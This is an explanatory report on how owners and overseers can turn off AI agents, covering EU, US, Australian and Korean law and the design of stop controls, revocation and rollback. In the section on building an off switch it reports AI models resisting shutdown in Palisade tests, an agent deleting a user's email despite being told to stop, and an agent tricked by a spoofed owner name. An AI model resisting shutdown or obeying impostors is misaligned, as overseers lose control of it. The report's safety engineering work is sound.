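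Microsoft lets only administrators turn its experimental Windows agents on or off. This prevents malware running in an ordinary account from changing the setting, and it lets one accountable department in a company decide for thousands of machines. The drawback is that people without administrator rights, including members of a household and most employees, can't turn the agents off. Microsoft could keep most of the advantages by letting only an administrator turn an agent on for the computer, while allowing each user to turn it off for herself.

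The last position leaves the choice to the vendor. Apple takes this position in macOS 27, as does Google with AI Overviews and with the AI tools in Docs and Slides, which Consumer Reports says people can't turn off. A vendor knows which features depend on which components, and can argue that buyers who disagree will go elsewhere. The Firefox figures lend this view some support, because if 96% of people never touch the controls, safe defaults may protect more people than a switch would. But Mozilla offers both, and its defaults are safe partly because nothing runs until someone opts in. A vendor that turns its AI on for everyone and offers no way to turn it off can't use the same defence.

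## What does the law require?

Few laws deal directly with switching off AI on a person's own device. The closest is the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which gives people a right to uninstall software. It mainly aims to stop large technology companies from shutting out competitors, so it helps an owner who wants a different AI more than one who wants no AI at all.

### The European right to uninstall

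The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and only for the services the Commission lists. Article 6(3) requires a gatekeeper to "allow and technically enable end users to easily un-install any software applications" on its operating system. The gatekeeper may refuse only if the application is both essential for the operating system or device to function and technically impossible for other companies to offer as a separate product. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* puts the maximum fine for breaking the DMA at 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

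The right covers the iPhone, the iPad, Android phones and Windows PCs, but not Macs, because the Commission has not designated macOS. Mac owners who can't delete Apple's models, which take up to 14 GB, therefore have no claim under Article 6(3), though iPhone owners in the EU may have one.

Gatekeepers have already had to make some built-in apps removable. Apple now lets iPhone owners in the EU delete Safari, Photos and Messages. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission closed an investigation into Apple without finding a breach after the company made changes. Google's compliance is more disputed. In its *Submission on DMA compliance Google* (2025), the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 asked the Commission to open proceedings over Article 6(3). Foo reported for Reuters that ARTICLE 19 and five other groups accused Google of designing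 Android to hide the option to disable its preinstalled apps. Article 6(3) requires that users be able to remove apps, so making them easy to disable would not be enough.

### Is a built-in model an application?

The DMA defines a software application as "any digital product or service that runs on an operating system". An assistant with its own app, such as Siri AI, easily fits this definition, and a background service that answers requests probably does too. A model fits less well. It is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't "run". The vendor could also argue that the model is part of the operating system, as Apple says of Apple Intelligence.

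That second argument is difficult to make because the DMA defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of the hardware or software and enables applications to run. Summarising a message is hardly a basic function, and Apple already sells devices in mainland China on which Apple Intelligence doesn't work. If calling a feature part of the system were enough, a gatekeeper could avoid Article 6(3) by moving any app into the system.

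The exception for essential applications doesn't fit a language model well either. Apple would have to show that iOS can't function without the model and that no other company could technically offer one separately, yet other companies already supply assistants and models that run on phones. Apple's better argument would be that competitors can't reproduce its model's connections to the rest of iOS. But if that is only because Apple withholds access, the obstacle isn't technical.

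A court might still decide that the owner can delete the assistant but not the model files it relies on. Someone who uninstalls a word processor doesn't expect to lose the fonts that other programs use, and a gatekeeper could make the same argument about a model that a dozen apps share. That argument seems to be untested.

### Integrity in Article 6

Article 6 lets gatekeepers protect the integrity of their systems in two situations. Article 6(4) lets them take measures against third-party apps and app stores that would endanger the device or its operating system. Article 6(7) requires them to give competitors access to their systems' features, but lets them take measures to keep that access from compromising the system. Both kinds of measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper must justify them.

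Article 6(3) has no proviso for integrity, so a gatekeeper that refuses to let people uninstall a component can't simply cite integrity. It has to show that the component meets both conditions of the exception. Microsoft's Defender, however useful, would probably fail because other companies sell antivirus programs separately.

This difference mostly makes sense, because installing another company's app can put malicious code on the device, whereas deleting the gatekeeper's own app adds no new code. It makes less sense for guard components, but a gatekeeper could reasonably ask for an administrator's confirmation before a user deletes one, as long as uninstalling stayed easy.

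### What the Commission has said about AI assistants

The Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026 and decided not to amend it. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the existing duties cover AI that is integral to a designated service. Separate AI services would need their own designation, and the Commission is considering whether some should count as "virtual assistants". The DMA has had that category from the start, but none of the 23 services designated by April was a virtual assistant.

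Lawyers disagree about how much the category covers. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that it could include ChatGPT or Claude, although the DMA's drafters had Siri and Amazon's Alexa in mind. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, stresses that a standalone AI product stays outside the DMA unless it fits an existing category, however large its market becomes. This question matters less for built-in components than for chatbots, because the operating systems that contain those components are already designated.

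So far the European Commission has concentrated on opening devices to competing assistants. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended on 16 July 2026 with a decision about 11 Android features that AI services use. BTW Media reports that these include voice activation, actions across apps and the models stored on the phone, and that Google must make most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), competitors will need certification for five of the features under a scheme that Google runs.

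The draft decision concerns access for competitors, not removal by owners, but Google might try to use it in a dispute about removal. The working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) describes the on-device models in the decision as "system-level" resources, which sounds more like a part of Android than an app. That description wouldn't settle whether owners may remove the models, because Article 6(7) covers features that a gatekeeper's own services use "regardless of whether those features are part of the operating system". A model can therefore be covered and still be one the owner may delete.

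An Android owner in Europe should therefore get more choice about which assistant has deep access to the phone. As a result, more companies' agents could get this access, and the owner will need a dependable way to stop each one they install.

The DMA gives users a more limited power over their data. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that more than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases. By comparison, only about 1% of Firefox users turned off all of the browser's AI. These are different choices, but people evidently refuse far more often when they are asked directly on a screen than when they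 have to find a setting. The Commission says it will keep assessing how the consent requirement applies to gatekeepers' new AI services.

### Why EU iPhones lack Siri AI

The DMA is also part of a dispute over whether Europeans get an AI component at all. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026) that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU with version 27 of their operating systems. EU users would still get it on Macs and Apple's headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA.

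Apple blamed the regulators' interpretation of the DMA, which would require it to give any competing assistant access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as it launched Siri AI. Apple had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same features safely. It had proposed introducing the intermediary over 18 months, while Siri AI was already available. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

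The European Commission says that nothing in the DMA prevents the launch. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the decision to delay "Apple's and Apple's only", according to AJC's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Commission says that Apple made no concrete proposal that would have complied, and that it asked to be exempt for 18 months or more. Regnier said an exemption was "not an option", according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

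Both sides may be describing the same offer, which Apple could call a gradual introduction and the Commission could call an exemption. If Siri AI had launched while the intermediary arrived in stages, competitors would have lacked some of its features for up to 18 months. Outsiders can't easily check, because the Commission's competition department refused a public request for the correspondence, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

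The tone between Apple and the EU has since softened. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June, which *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as constructive. In October, Apple wrote in its small print that it was working constructively with the EU (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones on 2 November. mobiFlip guesses in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that it will arrive in spring 2027.

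Apple argued against giving competitors access by warning that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos, and to alter files permanently. Neither side was arguing about an off switch, but Siri AI reads the same data and could also be hijacked, so this risk is also a good reason to let owners turn Siri AI off.

### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, requires a stop control, but only for some systems. Article 14 requires the company that builds a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Halting safely requires more than a simple off switch, which may stop an agent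 halfway through a task.

The organisation using the system must appoint overseers who can stop it. Article 26 requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, someone on its staff must be able to stop the ranking. The applicants don't get this control, although the ranking affects them most.

Most consumer assistants fall outside Article 14 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The high-risk purposes include hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, policing, running critical infrastructure, and acting as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Sorting a person's mail is not among them. A program that can only rank CVs may therefore need a stop control, while an agent that can delete everything in its owner's inbox does not. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also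 not "deployers" under the Act, so they have no duty to appoint overseers.

A general assistant can become high-risk if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts one to screen job applicants may take on the duties of the company that built it, including the duty to provide a stop control.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European lawmakers gave drivers an off switch in the vehicle rules, but the AI Act gives the switch to professionals rather than ordinary people.

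### Cases about bundled AI

Consumer law can apply to a vendor that hides the version without AI. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over its Microsoft 365 subscriptions, which include Word and Excel. Microsoft had added Copilot and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

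Microsoft did have a "Classic" plan, without Copilot and at the old price, but the ACCC says subscribers saw it only after they had begun to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to people who switched to Classic. The court had made no finding at that point, and the apology did not settle the claim for penalties.

The ACCC's case against Microsoft is about what the company told its customers. A win for the ACCC would punish Microsoft for concealing the plan without AI, but wouldn't require Microsoft or anyone else to sell one. It could still help people who want to avoid AI, because vendors often already have a version without it, and a duty to mention that version would be easy to obey.

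In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused its dominant position by building its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp. The assistant appeared in the search bar without users having asked for it, and they couldn't remove it. In November the authority widened the case to cover new WhatsApp terms that shut out competing chatbots, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while the investigation continued. It had set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the main case.

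The interim order protects other chatbot companies but doesn't let users switch off Meta AI. The European Commission has its own case about WhatsApp's terms, and in April 2026 it sent Meta a second set of charges aimed at letting competing assistants back in. As with Android, people may get more assistants in WhatsApp but still be unable to use it without one. The Italian authority could go further in its final decision, since the original complaint was that Meta had imposed the assistant on users.

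### The United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 6(3), though senators have proposed one more than once. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, introduced in 2021, would have barred the largest platforms from obstructing users who want to uninstall preinstalled apps, except where necessary for the platform's security or functioning. The Open App Markets Act, from the same year, would have required the owners of large app stores to let users hide or delete preinstalled apps. Neither became law, but senators reintroduced the Open App Markets Act in 2025. Both bills refer to apps, so they would raise the same question about shared models as the DMA does. Vendors would surely have used the security exception in the first bill, which is wider than anything in Article 6(3).

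Without such a law, Americans depend mainly on the Federal Trade Commission's general power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Sony BMG's hidden copy protection was an easy case. The case against an openly advertised assistant that wastes 14 GB is much weaker, though it would be stronger against an agent that leaked its users' mail and kept turning itself back on. The FTC can act only after harm has occurred or become likely, and its settlement with Sony BMG bound only that company.

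California came close to requiring a different kind of off switch, one held by the developer. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered AI models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training such a model, its developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

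SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied to developers, and the bill gave users no way to turn off an unwanted model on their own laptops.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to fully shut down their models. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the federal government could obtain a shutdown without such a law, though with less warning and fewer published rules than SB 1047 would have provided.

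### South Korea's rule on preinstalled apps

In 2014, years before the DMA, South Korean government guidelines told manufacturers and mobile networks to let people delete preinstalled apps that a phone didn't need for its basic functions. Rules under the Telecommunications Business Act later made this binding by forbidding companies to unfairly restrict the deletion of software that isn't essential to the device. India's Sanchar Saathi order of 2025 instead pushed manufacturers toward restricting deletion.

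The Korean test is simpler than the European one because a vendor's software only has to be essential, and not also something nobody else could supply. The word "unfairly" also gives the regulator room to accept a vendor's reasons. But the rule refers to software rather than applications, which makes it easier to apply to a model that has no icon. A Korean phone owner could argue that a language model isn't essential, because a phone can make calls and run apps well without one, as phones did until recently.

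### Which degrees of "off" the laws reach

The laws mostly deal with deleting an app or stopping a system at work. None guarantees that a disabled assistant on an ordinary PC or phone will stay disabled after an update, or gives the owner a way to verify that it has stopped.

| Law or case | Degree of "off" | Who holds the switch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 6(3) | Remove an app | User | Not macOS; shared models untested |
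| DMA, Article 5(2) | Revoke access, but only for combining data across services | User | The component keeps running |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Stop the system safely while it is working | Overseer in an organisation | Excludes most consumer assistants; starts in December 2027 |
| Australian case against Microsoft | None directly; could penalise hiding a plan without AI | Subscriber, by choosing the plan | Doesn't require vendors to offer such a plan |
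| Italian case against Meta | None so far | Nobody yet | Interim order protects competing chatbots |
| US rules on unfair practices | Possibly disable or remove, case by case | Depends on the settlement | Requires substantial injury |
| California's SB 1047 | Developer shutdown | Developer | Vetoed |
| South Korea's rule | Remove nonessential software | User | Concerns phones and similar devices; "unfairly" leaves room for exceptions |

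## How would an off switch for an AI agent have to be built?

The EU's AI Act requires a stop control for some systems but leaves its design to the companies that build them. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that qualified, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene where AI had spread false information or made biased assessments, and the technical means where physical machines and agents were involved.

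### A control the agent can't change

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but that failed when OpenClaw was deleting Summer Yue's email. Firmer instructions may not help. In tests by Palisade Research that Perez summarises, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, whose standing instructions are supposed to carry more weight.

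An AI model only produces text. An ordinary program, often called a harness, turns that text into clicks, file operations and messages. Perez argues that an off switch should act on this program and the accounts it uses, because closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model writes.

But the harness itself may not stop cleanly. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. The tests used no AI model. Khan wrote small programs that recorded exactly when each action took effect, and decided in advance what would count as a failure. With all six toolkits, an action could still take effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled. In most, this happened when a tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach.

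Requests for approval had a worse fault in all five toolkits that use them. Suppose an agent plans to refund a customer, which needs approval, and to send an email in the same step. The toolkit holds back the refund but sends the email while the person is still deciding, so rejecting the plan can't stop the email. With real models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more realistic tasks the models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

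Khan's fix is to make every action pass through a small gate outside the toolkit. The gate holds actions while a person decides and blocks them after a cancellation. It blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't block an action that bypasses it. An operating system is a good place for such a gate because it already controls access to files and the network.

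### Work that continues after the agent stops

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has delegated to another agent, tasks it has scheduled, or programs it has started that run independently. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing agents, warns that stopping an agent can even trigger further activity. It proposes keeping a record of everything each agent starts, in a place the agents can't edit. The shutdown control then uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke permissions. An operating system could do the same for an assistant on a laptop.

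An agent's work in other companies' data centres is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the agent appears to have stopped but can still act. For example, an agent reserves a hotel room and leaves a message in the booking service's queue to confirm it. The owner cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's login token, and sees its process end. The message is still in the queue, so the hotel charges her the next morning.

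In Zhu and Wang's solution, a central record cancels the owner's grant of authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service also has a "fence" at the point where an action becomes final, which blocks anything that depends on the cancelled grant. In their tests, an action that was already scheduled still went through when they cancelled only the task, or cancelled the grant without fences. Cancelling the grant with fences in place stopped it. The method doesn't affect work that somebody else has authorised, so a woman could stop her use of a shared agent without cancelling her brother's errands. But it works only if the outside services install fences, and an individual user can't force them to.

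The switch should withdraw the agent's authority before cleaning up its unfinished work. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia designed a system for the servers that run AI models. When a user changes a task, the system first withdraws the old run's permission to publish results and then limits its remaining work. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system let no outdated output through.

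An agent may also have used one login to obtain others, or passed some to helper agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends that revoking a login also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of helper agents. Even then, the agent may remain registered with a service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's current session from permanently removing its identity. A company can delete the identity from its central directory, but most households don't have one, so an owner may have to remove the agent separately at her mail provider and every shop. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a draft internet standard for revoking tokens globally, which was still unfinished in February 2026.

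### Updates and new features

Brink's *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* explains how to turn off Microsoft's agent features. One reader replied that they run a script for removing AI from Windows on every computer after every update, to undo whatever the update changed.

If a switch works from a list of features, an update can add a feature that isn't on the list, and that feature will run. A better switch would block a capability, such as loading a language model or running under an agent's account, so that a new feature that needs it stays off unless the owner makes an exception. Mozilla already promises that Firefox's general switch will cover future AI features.

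If an update damages the setting, the device should treat the agent as off, much as OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests when it fails. Updates also have to preserve the owner's exceptions, or a blind person could lose their image descriptions.

### What the status display should show

A settings page may show "Off" as soon as someone moves the switch, but this confirms only that the person asked for the agent to stop. Zhu and Wang's system reports that nothing can act any more, that something still can, or that the result is unknown. It never treats a timeout as success. A settings page built this way might report that the agent has stopped on this laptop but that the mail provider hasn't confirmed the shutdown, so the owner would know to check her mail account.

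*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that after a stop, no new tool starts, no further request goes to the model, open approval requests disappear, and helper agents stop. Tests covered these requirements, but when a stop closed an approval request, the harness wrongly reported to the model that the user had denied it. One stop test failed once in ten runs, and nobody found out why. The paper recommends testing a stop at every phase of the agent's work and repeating the most timing-sensitive cases thirty times.

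### Stopping an agent from another device

A remote stop command should go to the operating system, or to the service that controls the agent's logins, without passing through the model. The recipient has to check who sent it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of how agents respond to shutdown, the agent can choose whether to request a check of the command's cryptographic signature. In a product, the operating system should always check it. A stolen phone could still send a valid command, so the owner might let her phone stop the agent but not restart it.

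A stop command also can't reach a device that is offline. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that expire unless a controller keeps renewing them. If an agent's mail token lasts five minutes and the owner stops the renewals from her phone, the agent loses access to her mailbox within five minutes, even if its computer never receives a command. But the agent also loses access whenever the renewal service breaks down.

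### Agent accounts and workspaces in Windows

Microsoft's preview gives each agent an account with no administrator rights. The account comes with a workspace, which is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent can work there while the owner uses the PC, and it has only a limited view of what she is doing. Microsoft chose a session because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

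Giving an agent its own account makes an off switch easier to build. Windows could end every program running under that account, block new logins and remove its access to each folder without affecting the owner's programs. In preview versions from December 2025, Windows asks the owner before an agent opens her six main personal folders, and she can set a different rule for each agent. Agents can open shared folders whatever she chooses.

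According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Windows attributes everything in the workspace to the agent's identity, and a company's administrators can follow it with their usual event log tools. One of Microsoft's principles is that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions against a "tamper-evident audit log", but this is a design goal and doesn't show that the preview already had such a log.

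Microsoft has since built a broader system, Execution Containers, which became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported. Developers or administrators list the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft writes in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," so the agent can't add anything to the list.

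Some agents run inside the owner's session. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends this lighter arrangement, called process isolation, for coding agents that have to respond quickly. Process isolation makes it harder to stop an agent completely, because ending everything under the owner's account would also close her own programs. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says Windows can tag the programs and tokens an agent uses. An off switch would have to find and stop everything with that tag.

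| Requirement | What Windows offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A control the agent can't change | A setting that only an administrator can change; container rules outside the agent's control | The setting governs the workspace, not every agent on the PC |
| An end to everything the agent started | A separate account and session for its programs | Microsoft's instructions don't explain what happens to a task in progress |
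| Revoked logins | Withdrawal of access to personal folders | Withdrawal of logins at outside services |
| Survival of updates and coverage of new features | One setting for the whole PC | An assurance that the setting survives updates; coverage of Windows' other AI features |
| A truthful report | Activity logs under the agent's identity | Confirmation that all the agent's work has ended |
| Access from another device | Remote policies for company PCs | A similar control for households |

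Closing an agent has not always removed everything set up for it. On some company PCs, management profiles that Windows had created for agent accounts remained after the agent closed, and Microsoft said it was working on a fix.

Windows may eventually be able to prove that an agent is off. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) describes a preview feature that lets organisations verify that protections such as Secure Boot are on, with a hardware-backed report if they need stronger assurance. Microsoft could extend that report to agents.

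### An agent stopped while moving files

Suppose Porter, the invented assistant, is moving 600 photos from a laptop to an external disk. It copies each photo, checks the copy and then deletes the original. The owner presses the off switch after 240 photos have moved, while Porter is copying the next one. The other 359 are still only on the laptop.

If the system kills Porter at once, photo 241 exists as a complete original and a broken copy. No photo is lost, because Porter deletes an original only after checking the copy. But the collection is now split between two disks, and the system has three ways to deal with it:

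- **Finish.** At two photos a second, moving the remaining 360 takes three minutes. This is the wrong choice if Porter is moving the wrong photos or following an attacker's instructions.
- **Roll back.** Returning the 240 photos takes two minutes. If the owner has edited one of them since it moved, restoring the old version would destroy her edit.
- **Freeze.** The system leaves the 240 photos on the external disk, reports what has happened and waits for the owner to decide.

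Freezing is usually the best default because it makes no further changes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, similarly says that an interrupted agent should hold or cancel queued operations, save its progress, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume.

To offer these choices, the system must record the start and end of each move in a journal, writing the first entry before the move begins. If the journal shows a start but no end for photo 241, an ordinary program can delete the broken copy and keep the original. The agent shouldn't do this repair itself, since its behavior may be why the owner pressed the switch.

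Rolling back more complicated work requires saved states. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that lets both users and agents undo unwanted changes to a machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory along with its environment, because an agent might otherwise resume with a false idea of where the photos are. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks and found that even capable agents often made this kind of error, continuing with outdated assumptions after users changed their instructions.

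Restoring a saved state can also bring back things the owner wanted gone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses rollbacks that revive an agent's old authority or make it repeat an action. The system should therefore restore the photos without restoring revoked logins. Restoring a saved state also can't undo an email. If Porter has already told the owner's sister where to find the photos, it can only send a correction. If Porter ordered a photo album but lost its connection before the shop replied, trying again might buy a second one. According to the paper, a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the recipient discards duplicates.

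IEC 60204-1, an electrical safety standard for machines that Perez cites, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 cuts it after a controlled halt, and category 2 leaves it on after a controlled halt. Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops under a related standard, ISO 13850. For Porter, a category 1 stop would refuse new actions at once, allow a few seconds to finish the current photo, and then kill the process even if the photo was unfinished. A pause that leaves Porter loaded and able to resume is closer to category 2, so it shouldn't be the only stop available.

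### Search and accessibility without the model

An owner may keep an unwanted agent on because search stops working without it. Traditional search tools keep an index of the words in each document. Newer ones also use a model to build a second index, which stores each document's meaning as a list of numbers, so that a search for "car" can find a letter about a "vehicle". The model has to convert each search into numbers too, so the second index is useless when the model is off. If the system also keeps the word index, the owner can still find the letter without the model by searching for "vehicle".

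Screen readers mostly read out text and labels supplied by other programs, which doesn't require a language model. A model can add descriptions of unlabelled images. When the model is off, the screen reader should announce that an image has no description. People who can't do without the descriptions should be able to keep a small model that only describes images and has no access to mail or the network.

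Vendors can test these fallbacks by running the device with the model files missing. To prepare for failures, Perez recommends fallbacks that don't depend on AI. These fallbacks also help if the model breaks down while the owner still wants to use it.

### Protecting the switch from attackers

One confirmation is enough protection for stopping an AI agent, because malware gains little by stopping one. Stronger protection makes sense for turning an agent back on, and for turning off a guard component or an assistant that a disabled person relies on.

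| Protection | What it helps prevent | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence, such as pressing a key on the device | Changes by malware or a remote attacker | She can't use the switch from elsewhere, and some disabled people can't reach the key |
| Restart before the change takes effect | Quiet changes while the system is running | Several minutes and perhaps unsaved work |
| Delay | Changes by a thief or scammer in a hurry | The component keeps running in the meantime |
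| Notice to another person or device | Secret changes by a thief or relative | Less privacy, especially if an abusive partner receives the notice |

No single protection works against everyone. Requiring physical presence doesn't stop a phone scammer, who can persuade the owner to press the key herself. A delay might, since it gives her time to ask somebody else. Apple uses one in Stolen Device Protection, which can make an iPhone's owner wait an hour to change certain security settings when the phone is away from familiar places.

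A delay on the agent's own stop button would be dangerous. An agent that deletes 50 messages a minute would delete 3,000 during an hour's wait. A delay in turning the agent on is much less harmful, because the owner only goes without its help for an hour.

Chromebooks combine several of these protections. To turn off the check on the operating system, the owner has to use the keyboard during startup, restart, and accept the loss of the data stored on the device. A warning then appears at every start, so the next user knows the check is off. This process is reasonable for a setting few people change, but far too burdensome for turning off an assistant.

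### Hardware switches

A software switch can stop an agent but leave search running, and it can keep a separate setting for each user. However, it depends on the software beneath it, which may be faulty or under an attacker's control. A hardware switch that breaks a circuit avoids this problem, and the owner can see which way it is set. Purism's Librem 5 phone, for example, has one switch for the cellular modem, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the camera and microphone.

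An AI agent has no circuit of its own that a switch could cut, and if a switch cut power to a PC's AI chip, the agent might use the main processor or a model in a data centre instead. Cutting the network connection would block access to the data centre, but it would also end any video call the owner was on, and tasks already running elsewhere would continue. Holding down the power button stops everything on the PC even if Windows has frozen, though the agent may start again when the PC does.

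A vendor could instead connect a physical button to the firmware or the kernel, which would stop the agent. Malware couldn't hide this button the way it could hide one on the screen, and the software could still finish copying the current photo. But the button would fail if the firmware or kernel failed.

A reliable stop button helps only if someone presses it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man fell and got caught in an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, passengers went past without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An owner who has never used an agent's stop control may also not think of it in an emergency, so setup should have her try it once.

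Perez also cites proposals, including one by James Petrie, to build off switches into the chips that run large AI models. These switches are meant mainly to help governments and chip owners control powerful computing equipment. A laptop owner would gain little from such a switch if somebody else held the key.
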